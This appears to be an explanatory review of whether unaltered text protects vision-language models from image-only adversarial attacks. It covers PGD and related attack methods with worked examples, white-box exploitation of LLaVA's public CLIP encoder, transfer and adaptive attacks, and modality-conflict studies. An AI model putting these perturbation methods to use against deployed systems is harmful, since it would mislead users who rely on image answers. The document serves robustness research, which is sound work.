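# Whether Clean Text Protects Vision-Language Models from Image-Only Adversarial Attacks

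## Vision-language models and image-only attacks

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and some text and produces an output that depends on both, such as a description of a photograph, an answer to a question about a chart, or a score for how well a caption fits a picture. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all accept images this way. Their makers have not published the designs, so researchers who study the internals of these models work mainly with open ones.

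Vision-language models share a weakness with earlier image-recognition systems. An attacker can cause a confident wrong output by changing an image's pixels by amounts that a person would not notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery of this effect to 2013. Most of the early work concerned classifiers, which receive only an image. A vision-language model also receives text, which the attacker often cannot control, because the person who posts a picture online is rarely the person who later asks an assistant about it. The question here is whether the unaltered text prevents the altered image from changing the output.

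Here, the text stream means all the text a model receives alongside the image: a question, an instruction, added context, candidate labels or captions. An image-only attack changes only the image, while a joint attack changes both the image and the text stream. The failures considered here are wrong descriptions, answers and matches. Attacks that use images to get past a model's safety refusals are a separate subject.

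### Where the image and the text meet

How much clean text could help depends partly on the point at which it meets the image inside the model. In a dual encoder the two meet only at the very end. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network, the vision encoder, turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers). A second network does the same for the text. The model then compares the two vectors by their cosine similarity:

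$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $t$ is the text, and $f$ and $g$ are the two encoders. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, and training raised the similarity of matching pairs and lowered that of every other combination. To classify a photograph, a user supplies a list of labels as text, and the model picks the label with the highest similarity.

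Suppose a dual encoder gives a photograph of a dog a score of 0.31 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 with "a photo of a cat". An attacker alters the pixels until the scores are 0.19 and 0.27, so the model labels the dog a cat. Keeping the text clean doesn't prevent this error, because the attacker only needs to move the image vector relative to the two fixed text vectors. The clean text also provides no way to detect that the image vector has moved.

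Generative models are the other design. They write text, and they do so by feeding the vision encoder's output into a large language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA in about the simplest way possible. CLIP's vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, and a projector (in the first version a single matrix) converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for words. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the dimensions for the later LLaVA-1.5: 576 image vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which the projector expands to 5,120 numbers. The model joins these to the vectors of the user's question and processes the whole sequence as if it were all text. It then writes its answer $a$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with probability

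$$p(a\mid x,t)=\prod_{i} p(a_i\mid x,t,a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it.

LLaVA has no component that checks the image against the text or selects which to rely on. Training determines how much each influences the output, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to its training on instructions and responses rather than to its architecture.

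*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts a larger module, the Q-Former, between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors of 768 numbers each, which draw information from the encoder's output. For one of the encoders used, that output is 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, and only the 32 resulting vectors go on to the language model, a roughly tenfold compression. Li and colleagues describe the Q-Former as a bottleneck that passes on the most useful visual information and drops the rest. Adversarial perturbations may still get through, because training rewards the Q-Former for passing on whatever helps predict captions, and a perturbation that imitates such information has no obvious reason to be filtered out.

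In BLIP-2, the user's text enters at the language model, after the Q-Former has finished. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also gives the instruction to the Q-Former, which then extracts different information from the same picture for a question about the weather than for one about a person's hat. In an ordinary test with no attack, removing the instruction from the Q-Former lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 70.4% to 63.4% in the version built on the language model FlanT5-XL. Of the four models, InstructBLIP gives the text its earliest influence over what the model takes from the image.

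The vision encoder processes the image before any text has an effect. An attacker who corrupts the encoder's output therefore corrupts the visual information that every later stage uses, whatever the question. LLaVA is further exposed because Liu and colleagues never changed the weights of its CLIP encoder during training, so anyone who downloads CLIP has an exact copy of the component that turns LLaVA's images into vectors.

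### What the text contains in each task

Researchers test these models mostly on three tasks, and the text stream differs in each. In retrieval, the model picks the caption that matches an image from a pool of captions, or the image that matches a caption, so the text stream is either the pool or the single caption. In captioning, the model describes the image, and the text stream is only an instruction; Liu and colleagues, for instance, used differently worded requests for a brief description. In visual question answering, the text stream is a question about the image. For a generative model, captioning and question answering are the same operation with different prompts, as *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (2023) explains.

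A more important division cuts across the tasks. Some text carries evidence about the answer, and some only poses the task. "Describe this image" could accompany any picture in the world, and a model with a corrupted view of the picture can get nothing from it. Added context is another matter. Some ScienceQA questions come with a written passage, which Liu and colleagues placed in the prompt together with the question, and a model may be able to answer from the passage alone. Dai and colleagues did something similar for pictures that contain writing: they ran the images through text recognition and added the recognised words to the instruction. If those words include the number on a bus, the language model can report the number without any help from the vision encoder. (An attacker might of course disturb the text recognition too, in which case the text stream is no longer clean.)

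Questions fall between the extremes. "What colour is the bus?" reveals that there is a bus and limits the plausible answers to about a dozen words, some much more common than others. A list of candidate answers narrows the choices further. For multiple-choice tests, Dai and colleagues had the model compute a likelihood for each candidate and took the highest, so no perturbation could produce an answer outside the list. With four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time.

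### The attack as an optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard mathematical form of an attack on an image classifier: find the permitted change to the image that makes the model's error as large as possible. For a vision-language model the formula needs one more symbol, $t$, for the text stream:

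$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(M(x+\delta,\,t),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

$M$ is the model, $y$ is the correct output, and $\delta$ is the change to the image. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The attacker searches only over $\delta$ and leaves the text unchanged. The text still affects the search, because a different question gives a different loss for the same image.

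The first constraint keeps $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, the size of the largest entry in $\delta$, within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so no colour value in any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The images that satisfy it form the ε-ball around the original. Budgets usually appear as fractions of 255 because colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels. The second constraint keeps the result a valid image, with values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number of values, $d$, is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used to train BLIP-2.

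The loss that the attacker maximises depends on the task. Against a dual encoder, it can be the negative of the similarity between the image and its true caption. Against a generative model, it is usually the negative log-probability of the correct text. Both losses give an untargeted attack, in which any wrong output counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one output, such as a particular false caption, and minimises the loss for that output instead. This is normally harder because most wrong outputs do not count.

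Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual way to search. At every step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which tells for each colour value whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss, and then moves every value by a fixed amount in the harmful direction:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

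For example, the red value of one pixel might be 120 in the original image, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, all in units of 1/255. The value must then stay between 112 and 128. Earlier steps have brought it to 127, where the gradient is +0.0003. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so it raises the value by 2, to 129. This exceeds the budget, so the projection sets the value to 128. If the gradient had been −0.0003, the value would have dropped to 125 and needed no projection. The same step changes all the other values in the image, and the attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats.

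Such small changes have a large effect because the image has so many values. If changing any one value by one level shifted the loss by only 0.00001, then changing all 150,528 values by two levels, each in the harmful direction, would raise the loss by about 3. When the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, a rise of 3 divides the probability by about 20, so the probability of a correct answer would fall from 0.90 to about 0.04. Real loss functions curve, so the estimate holds only near the starting point, which is why the attack takes many small steps.

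Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, were less confident in PGD as people run it in practice, with a fixed step size and a standard loss. Their variant, APGD, starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image found so far. Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), instead searches for the smallest change that works. It minimises the squared size of the change plus a weighted penalty that stays positive until the attacker's chosen label outscores all others.

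A model's measured robustness can depend on the choice of attack. Croce and Hein describe a published classifier that appeared robust because its gradients were zero for almost every colour value, which left PGD with no gradient to follow. Dividing the model's internal scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, restored the gradients, and the measured accuracy under attack was then much lower. Croce and Hein also ran APGD and three companion attacks on more than 50 models from earlier papers, and found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack may still lower it.

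### What the attacker knows

PGD needs gradients, so the attacker must have access to the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has this access to the whole model or to the part under attack. LLaVA's CLIP encoder is public, so an attacker can run a white-box attack on it without using the language model.

An attacker without access to the target model's weights can compute the perturbation on a different model and hope it also works on the target. These transfer attacks are the realistic case for most commercial systems, and they are usually weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on attacked versions of the small images in CIFAR-10. Their best network kept 46% accuracy under a white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. Surviving a transferred image is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a white-box attack.

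A defence that stops perturbations made without knowledge of it may fail once the attacker takes it into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, with full knowledge of it. For example, if a defence rewords the user's question, an adaptive attacker optimises the image against the reworded versions. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks.

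### Measures of damage

Researchers score question answering and classification by accuracy, the share of correct answers. They score retrieval by recall@1, the share of searches in which the right item comes first. Captions have no single correct wording, so researchers use CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with several human descriptions of the same image and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. CIDEr is not a percentage and can exceed 100. On unaltered images, BLIP-2 reached an accuracy of 65.0% on the question-answering set VQAv2, a CIDEr of 121.6 on the captioning set NoCaps, and a recall@1 of 97.6% when matching Flickr photographs to captions. A 40-point drop means something different on each scale, so it is unsafe to rank tasks by the size of the drop.

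Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim, and its value depends on what the researcher counts. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 clean images, and an attack causes errors on 600 of those 800, while the 200 images the model already got wrong stay wrong. The success rate is 75% among the images the model originally got right. It is 80% under the definition that Akhtar and colleagues give for the closely related fooling rate, which is the percentage of adversarial images with an incorrect prediction. Accuracy under attack is 20% whichever definition is used.

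### The text-only baseline

None of these measures can show by itself whether the text protected the output. A model that ignores the image altogether gives the same answers before and after an attack, and its accuracy does not move. It looks perfectly robust, and it is useless for questions about pictures. The remedy is to measure a text-only baseline, the model's score when it gets the text stream but no useful image, and to compare accuracy on attacked images with that. The share of the image's contribution that survives the attack is then

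$$r=\frac{A_{\text{attacked}}-A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{text}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. Four invented models show how differently the same kind of result can read.

| Model | Clean images | Attacked images | Text only | Surviving share $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 45% | 44% | 3% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | undefined |
| C | 70% | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| D | 80% | 20% | 44% | −67% |

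Attacked accuracy alone overstates Model A's robustness. Nearly all of its 45% comes from questions that can be guessed without the image, and the attack wiped out what the image had added. Model B lost nothing because it never used the image. Model C is the only one of the four with real robustness, since it kept most of what it gained from the image. Model D did worse with the attacked image than it would have done with no image, which means the attack made it miss questions it would have got right from the text alone.

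The comparison also shows that "protects" can mean two things. In the stronger sense, which is what a user would want, clean text keeps accuracy close to its level on clean images. In the weaker sense, clean text only keeps accuracy from falling below the text-only baseline, because the model relies on the text once the image is useless. Clean text protects Model A only in the weaker sense and doesn't protect Model D in either sense.

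Baselines vary a great deal between tasks. A model that guesses gets about 50% on yes-or-no questions, and may get more on questions with a common answer. Given only a captioning instruction, a model can write only a generic sentence. A dual encoder without an image has nothing to compare its captions with, so its baseline is chance, which is 0.1% when one caption in a thousand is correct. The baseline is less clear for generative models that score captions, because they can favour a fluent or familiar sentence whatever the image shows. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) corrects BLIP-2's retrieval scores for such preferences. Attack damage also varies with the text supplied, so each prompt needs its own baseline.

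How a researcher removes the image also matters. They can leave it out, replace it with a grey rectangle, or swap in an unrelated photograph. A grey rectangle is unlike anything in the training data and may cause odd behaviour of its own, while an unrelated photograph can mislead the model, so it is safer to try more than one method. It also helps to compare results question by question, because equal totals can hide different answers. A model that scores 44% both without the image and under attack may have got different questions right in each case, which would mean the attack did more than remove the information in the image.

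Some published scores are already so low that an attack could reduce them little further. Dai and colleagues tested BLIP-2 with the language model Vicuna-7B on VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about where things are in a picture, and measured 50.0% accuracy on clean images, about what guessing would achieve. If the model was not using the images, an image-only attack would not change that score.

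## Experiments with conflicting images and text

A modality conflict occurs when an image and its accompanying text support different answers. For example, the text may truthfully state that a bus is red, while an attacker has altered the photograph so that the model, given the image alone, answers "blue". Such conflicts also arise without an attacker, as when a search system fetches the wrong document or a clerk mislabels a scan, and researchers have studied them mainly for that reason. Their experiments do not optimise the image or the text against the model, but the results are still relevant to attacks because they measure how strongly text influences the model's answer when the image contradicts it. If a model almost always followed the text, an attacker who controlled only the image would have little influence over its answer, as long as the text contained the answer.

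### Models that follow the text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on four tasks that normally depend on the image: answering questions about photographs (VQAv2), answering questions about scanned documents (DocVQA), solving mathematics problems with figures (MathVista), and naming the brand behind a web page from a screenshot. They added text to each of 5,500 questions in three versions: a matching passage that led to the right answer, a false passage that led to a wrong one, and an irrelevant passage from a Wikipedia article. GPT-4o wrote most of the matching and false passages. In the brand task, the text was the page's HTML code, where a fraudster can insert another company's name. The researchers also warned the model in each prompt that the text might contain errors.

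Every model answered each question with the image alone, with the passage alone and with both. Deng and colleagues then took the questions on which the first two answers differed and computed a text preference ratio:

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of combined answers that agree with the passage-only answer, and $p_{\text{image}}$ is the share that agree with the image-only answer. Six of the ten models gave these results on VQAv2 with false passages:

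| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Accuracy with a false passage | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Deng and colleagues call the general pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose accuracy fell by 51 points even though the picture was intact and the prompt contained a warning, but not Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy didn't fall. The ratio excludes answers that match neither the image nor the text. Qwen2-VL-7B has a low ratio but still lost 35 points, which suggests that it gave many such answers. Losses also varied by task. On the brand task, Qwen2-VL-7B lost only about three points, while Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell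 from 87.4% to 41.4%.

Larger language models reduced the effect without removing it. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the text preference ratio fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. The model Phi3.5 followed all three kinds of passage more often when Deng and colleagues put the text before the image instead of after it. Instructions had little effect; telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image rather than the text lowered its average ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%.

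In these experiments the picture is right and the text is wrong, the reverse of an image-only attack. Relying heavily on text is a fault here, but it would help under an image-only attack if the text were true and contained the answer. The fine-tuning results show that a model that learns to discount text also gets less help from true text. When Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 extra examples, including some with false passages, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 71.3% with false passages but fell from 92.3% to 87.6% with matching passages.

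The passages are also unusually informative. GPT-4o wrote them so that a reader could answer the question without seeing the picture, and people who ask an assistant about a photograph rarely include the answer.

### Models that follow the image

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired each picture with a caption naming the wrong thing, such as a photograph of a dog with "a photo of a cat", and asked either what the image showed or what the caption said. The model chose from five options, which included both the image's label and the caption's. They tested four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on pictures from four standard image-classification sets and a set of bird photographs labelled by colour.

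Two models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, did much worse when asked to report the caption. They often named what was in the picture instead, even though the caption was in plain text. InstructBLIP's Q-Former receives the instruction, so early access to the text evidently doesn't make a model follow it. LLaVA-1.5 showed the opposite bias on two of the five sets, often answering questions about the image based on the false caption.

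Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy varied by dataset. When asked about the image, it was right 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, and 34.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. When asked about the caption, it was right 86.0% of the time on Pascal VOC and 98.3% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels square, so they may have had too little detail to outweigh a clear caption.

Hua and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, to recover the picture's label, the caption's label, and whether the two agreed. On Pascal VOC, the probes recovered both labels with high accuracy after the early layers, and the accuracy of the agreement probe approached 100% in the final layers. The information that the inputs conflict is therefore present in the model, and the wrong answers come from how later processing uses it. When Hua and colleagues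 multiplied the output of one attention head (a small component that moves information between positions in the sequence) by 10, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at reporting captions on Pascal VOC rose from 86.0% to 96.3%, while its accuracy at reporting images fell from 91.7% to 73.5%.

The probe result offers limited support for using clean text to expose an attacked image, because a conflict signal shows that the image and caption disagree but not which one is false.

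### Confidence and task

Together, these two studies rule out a fixed preference shared by all models. Deng and colleagues had already noticed that models tended to follow whichever input let them answer with more certainty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, made that observation precise with artificial pictures whose difficulty they could control. They might pair a clear red square with the sentence "the square is blue", or a small, half-hidden square with the statement that its colour matches a morpho butterfly's wings.

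They measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answer, which is near zero when one word has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more words. With $H^{(t)}$ for the entropy given the text alone and $H^{(v)}$ for the entropy given the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}}=\frac{2\,(H^{(t)}-H^{(v)})}{H^{(t)}+H^{(v)}}$$

If the text alone gives an entropy of 0.5 and the image alone gives 1.5, the value is −1, so the text is the easier of the two. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this value rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value at which they followed each input half the time. It was near or above zero for the LLaVA models but negative for the Qwen models, which followed the two inputs equally often only when the text was clearly easier than the image.

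This counts against the idea that a model relies on the text when the image is unreliable. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible answers, regardless of whether the most likely answer is true. A blurred photograph spreads the probability over many answers, which raises $H^{(v)}$ and makes the model more likely to follow the text. A successful targeted attack concentrates the probability on one false answer, which lowers $H^{(v)}$. If the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found also holds for attacked images, such an attack would make the model more likely to follow the image.

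How far a model's preference shifts between image and text also depends on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) kept each conflict fixed and made either the image or the text progressively harder to read. Their arithmetic items paired a picture of one written word problem with the text of a different problem. Their 229 chart items paired a chart with a written report that gave a different value. They measured how far a model's preference, in log-probability per token, moved towards the source that stayed clean.

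On the arithmetic set GSM8K, Idefics3-8B's preference moved by a median of 0.75 when the image deteriorated and 4.84 when the text did. On the charts, it moved by 7.38 when the chart deteriorated and 4.48 when the report did. Five of the six open models, all but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had the same pattern on arithmetic, and all six reacted more strongly to a damaged chart than to a damaged report. Ghosh and colleagues got the same direction when they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables, so bars and axes are not the cause, but the researchers could not isolate what is. One difference between the tasks is that the arithmetic images consist entirely of writing, while finding a number in a chart takes more interpretation than finding it in a report.

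Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, also favoured the report more when the chart deteriorated. With a lightly blurred chart, GPT-5.6-Luna gave the report's figure in only 3.5% of the answers that matched one source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4%. Both gave it much more often once the damage was moderate or heavy. Neither model showed "blind faith in text" on this task. A defender would want clean text to produce the shift seen under heavy damage, but the models shifted because the chart had become hard to read.

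### A formula for combining the two inputs

The smooth average curves that Zhang and colleagues plotted could come from a model that mixes its two inputs or from one that relies entirely on whichever input it is more confident about. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) set out to distinguish these possibilities in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They took their approach from research on human perception, where people who see and hear conflicting signals tend to give more weight to the more reliable one.

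Each of their examples has a question $q$, a passage $t$, an image $v$, and two candidate answers: $a_T$, which the passage supports, and $a_V$, which the image supports. In one example the question asks for the colour of the sky, the passage describes it as overcast and grey, and the photograph shows a clear blue sky. The quantity to explain is the joint log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one answer is than the other:

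$$s_J=\log\big(P(a_T\mid q,t,v)\,/\,P(a_V\mid q,t,v)\big)$$

If the log-odds $s_J$ are positive, the passage's answer $a_T$ is more likely than the image's answer $a_V$, and if they are negative, it is less likely. The probability of $a_T$ against $a_V$ is $1/(1+e^{-s_J})$, which is 0.50 when $s_J = 0$ and 0.88 when $s_J = 2$.

Bayes' rule states that the probability of an answer given the evidence is proportional to the probability of the evidence given the answer, times the probability of the answer beforehand. In a ratio of two answers the constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

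$$s_J=\log\frac{P(t,v\mid a_T,q)}{P(t,v\mid a_V,q)}+\log\frac{P(a_T\mid q)}{P(a_V\mid q)}$$

The second term is the prior, $\pi_0$, which is the model's preference between the two answers given the question alone. For example, if asked "What colour is the sky?" with no picture or passage, the model would probably favour blue.

Barua and colleagues then assume that, once the answer is fixed, the passage and the image are independent pieces of evidence. In symbols, $P(t,v\mid a,q)=P(t\mid a,q)\,P(v\mid a,q)$. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the joint term splits into one part for each input:

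$$s_J=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(t\mid a_T,q)}{P(t\mid a_V,q)}}_{e_T}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(v\mid a_T,q)}{P(v\mid a_V,q)}}_{e_V}+\pi_0$$

The text evidence $e_T$ is how far the passage moves the model towards $a_T$, and the visual evidence $e_V$ is how far the image moves it towards $a_T$. When the image supports $a_V$, $e_V$ is negative.

These two quantities can't be observed directly, but they can be calculated from the model's log-odds. When the model gets the question and the passage without the image, its log-odds are $s_T=e_T+\pi_0$. Subtracting the prior $\pi_0$, which is the log-odds from the question alone, gives $e_T$. The same calculation with the image in place of the passage gives $e_V$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds for the sky question are −1 from the question alone, 3 with the passage and −3 with the image. Then $e_T$ is 4, $e_V$ is −2, and the predicted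 log-odds with both the passage and the image are $4-2-1=1$. Adding 3 and −3 would give 0, which is wrong because it counts the prior twice.

A real model may give one input more or less influence than this sum allows. The last step therefore adds two weights:

$$s_J=\beta_T\,e_T+\beta_V\,e_V+\pi_0$$

The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the same for every example in a data set, while $e_T$, $e_V$ and $\pi_0$ vary by example. If $\beta_T/\beta_V$ is above 1, the model gives text evidence more weight than equally strong visual evidence. A model may follow the text because the passage contains stronger evidence or because the model gives text more weight. Separating the weights from the evidence distinguishes these two reasons, which earlier studies could not do.

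### How well the formula predicts

Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 conflicting examples from DocVQA, VQAv2 and RealworldQA, a set of everyday scenes, and ran four open models on them. They blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced words in each passage with random ones at six levels, from none to all. Together, the levels form a grid of 36 combinations.

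They fitted the two weights on the 11 cells in which at most one input was damaged. They then predicted the model's preferences in the other 25, where both were damaged, on examples they had not used for fitting. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. The table shows the $R^2$ of the formula and three rival rules, averaged over the three data sets.

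| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident input | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add the evidence, both weights fixed at 1 | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
| Fitted weights plus an interaction term | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |

The formula reaches 0.80 to 0.86 for three models and 0.69 for Gemma3. The rule "follow the more confident input", which uses only whichever of $s_T$ and $s_V$ is further from zero, does worse by 0.22 to 0.35. The weaker input therefore still has some influence on these models. The interaction term, which lets the effect of the passage depend on how strongly the image favours an answer, adds almost nothing. This supports the assumption that the evidence from the two inputs is additive. In larger versions of three of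 the models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the formula reaches 0.76 to 0.87.

The fitted values show that a model can appear to have "blind faith in text" while giving text less weight than images, because the passage is so explicit. With clean inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average visual evidence in all four models and on every data set. This is unsurprising, because the passage states the answer and the image needs interpreting. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash nevertheless gave visual evidence more weight. For Qwen3.5-4B on VQAv2, the weights were 0.426 for text and 0.756 for vision, and the average evidence was 6.13 from the passage and −3.01 from the image. The contributions were therefore $0.426\times6.13=2.61$ and $0.756\times(-3.01)=-2.28$. Adding the prior of −0.15 leaves a total of 0.18, slightly in favour of the text.

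The scores only approximate log-odds because Barua and colleagues averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens to avoid penalizing long answers. To check the scores, they let the models reason before choosing between the two answers. Among choices that stayed the same when the answer labels were swapped, 75% to 82% agreed with the sign of $s_J$. Agreement rose to between 82% and 94% where the preference was strongest.

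### The formula applied to an attack

The same formula can describe an image-only attack, illustrated here with invented numbers. Let $a_T$ be the true answer, which a clean passage supports to some degree, and let $a_V$ be the attacker's false answer, so that positive values favour the truth. Set both weights to 1 and the prior to 0, and let the attacked image contribute $e_V=-4$. With no evidence in the text, $s_J$ is −4 and the probability of the true answer is about 0.02. Text evidence of 2 raises it to 0.12, and text evidence of 5 raises it to 0.73. These probabilities can be compared with those for an image so blurred that it contributes nothing, and with those for a model that follows only its more confident input.

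| Text evidence $e_T$ | Useless image ($e_V=0$) | Attacked image ($e_V=-4$), evidence added | Attacked image ($e_V=-4$), more confident input followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

With text evidence of 2, the model is confidently right when the image is useless but usually wrong when the image is attacked. The useless image leaves the model at its text-only baseline, and the attack pushes it below. The last column shows why it matters how the model combines text and image evidence. If models simply followed the more confident input, moderate text would give no protection and strong text would give nearly complete protection. Because the evidence adds, any true text helps somewhat, but even strong text leaves some risk.

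The true answer is the more probable one when $s_J$ is above zero:

$$\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0>0$$

With an attacked image, $e_V$ is negative and equals $-|e_V|$. Moving that term and the prior to the other side, and dividing by $\beta_T$, gives the condition for the text to prevail:

$$e_T>\frac{\beta_V\,|e_V|-\pi_0}{\beta_T}$$

The threshold is 4 in the illustration, but it changes considerably with real weights. With Qwen3.5-4B's fitted weights for VQAv2 and the same invented attack, the passage must contribute more than $0.756\times4/0.426\approx7.1$. The average clean passage contributed 6.1, so a typical passage would not overcome the attack. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B's weights, 0.855 for text and 0.590 for vision, the threshold is about 2.8 and the average passage contributed 4.8, so a typical passage would keep the model's answer correct. An attack strength of 4 is not extreme, since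 the average clean VQAv2 image gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B visual evidence of 3.4 in size.

Most users supply no passage, so $e_T$ is usually zero. The question can still counter the attack through the prior, but only if $\pi_0$ exceeds $\beta_V|e_V|$, which is about 3.0 for Qwen3.5-4B under this attack. The model's prior in the VQAv2 examples averaged −0.15 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the question would seldom outweigh the attacked image when both answers are plausible.

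The condition also has to hold for every false answer an attacker might choose, because $e_T$ and $\pi_0$ describe one pair of answers at a time. The question "What colour is the bus?" is strong evidence against "giraffe" but gives almost no evidence for red over blue, so an attacker who only needs the model to answer wrongly can choose blue. A passage stating that the bus is red, however, is evidence against all the other colours.

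### Damaged images and attacked images

The illustration assumes that the formula still works when the visual evidence comes from an attack, which these experiments did not test. Barua and colleagues name adversarial attacks in their introduction as one source of conflict, but the two further kinds of damage they test in section 4.4 are not adversarial. One blacks out a growing share of the image's pixels, chosen at random. The other replaces the passage with versions that give progressively vaguer support for its answer. For a picture of a skier, the most specific version names the brand of his skis, and the vaguest describes how he steers between the gates.

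The formula did well on both. The researchers reused the weights they had fitted on blur and word noise, and for each of the four models $R^2$ came within 0.021 of what newly fitted weights achieved. This is good reason to think the weights are stable under ordinary damage, but all of that damage weakens the evidence in the image or text. Blur and black pixels move $e_V$ towards zero, whereas an attacker can move it past zero, towards an answer the original picture never supported.

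The amount of change to the pixels doesn't explain the difference. At the moderate level, Ghosh and colleagues blurred the chart and then added random noise with a standard deviation of 15 brightness levels. Noise of that size moves more than half of the colour values by over 8 levels, beyond the common attack budget of 8/255, yet it makes the chart hard to read rather than acting like an attack. The effects of random changes on the loss mostly cancel. In the earlier example of an attack, 150,528 values each moved by two levels in the harmful direction, which raised the loss by about 3. If the directions were random, the loss would typically change by about 0.008, because the total effect would grow only with the square root of the number of values.

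The formula may also hold for some attacks. The experiments include undamaged pictures that strongly contradict the passage, so the formula covers strong visual evidence. If an attack makes the vision encoder's output resemble its output for an ordinary photograph of something else, the model might therefore behave much as the formula predicts.

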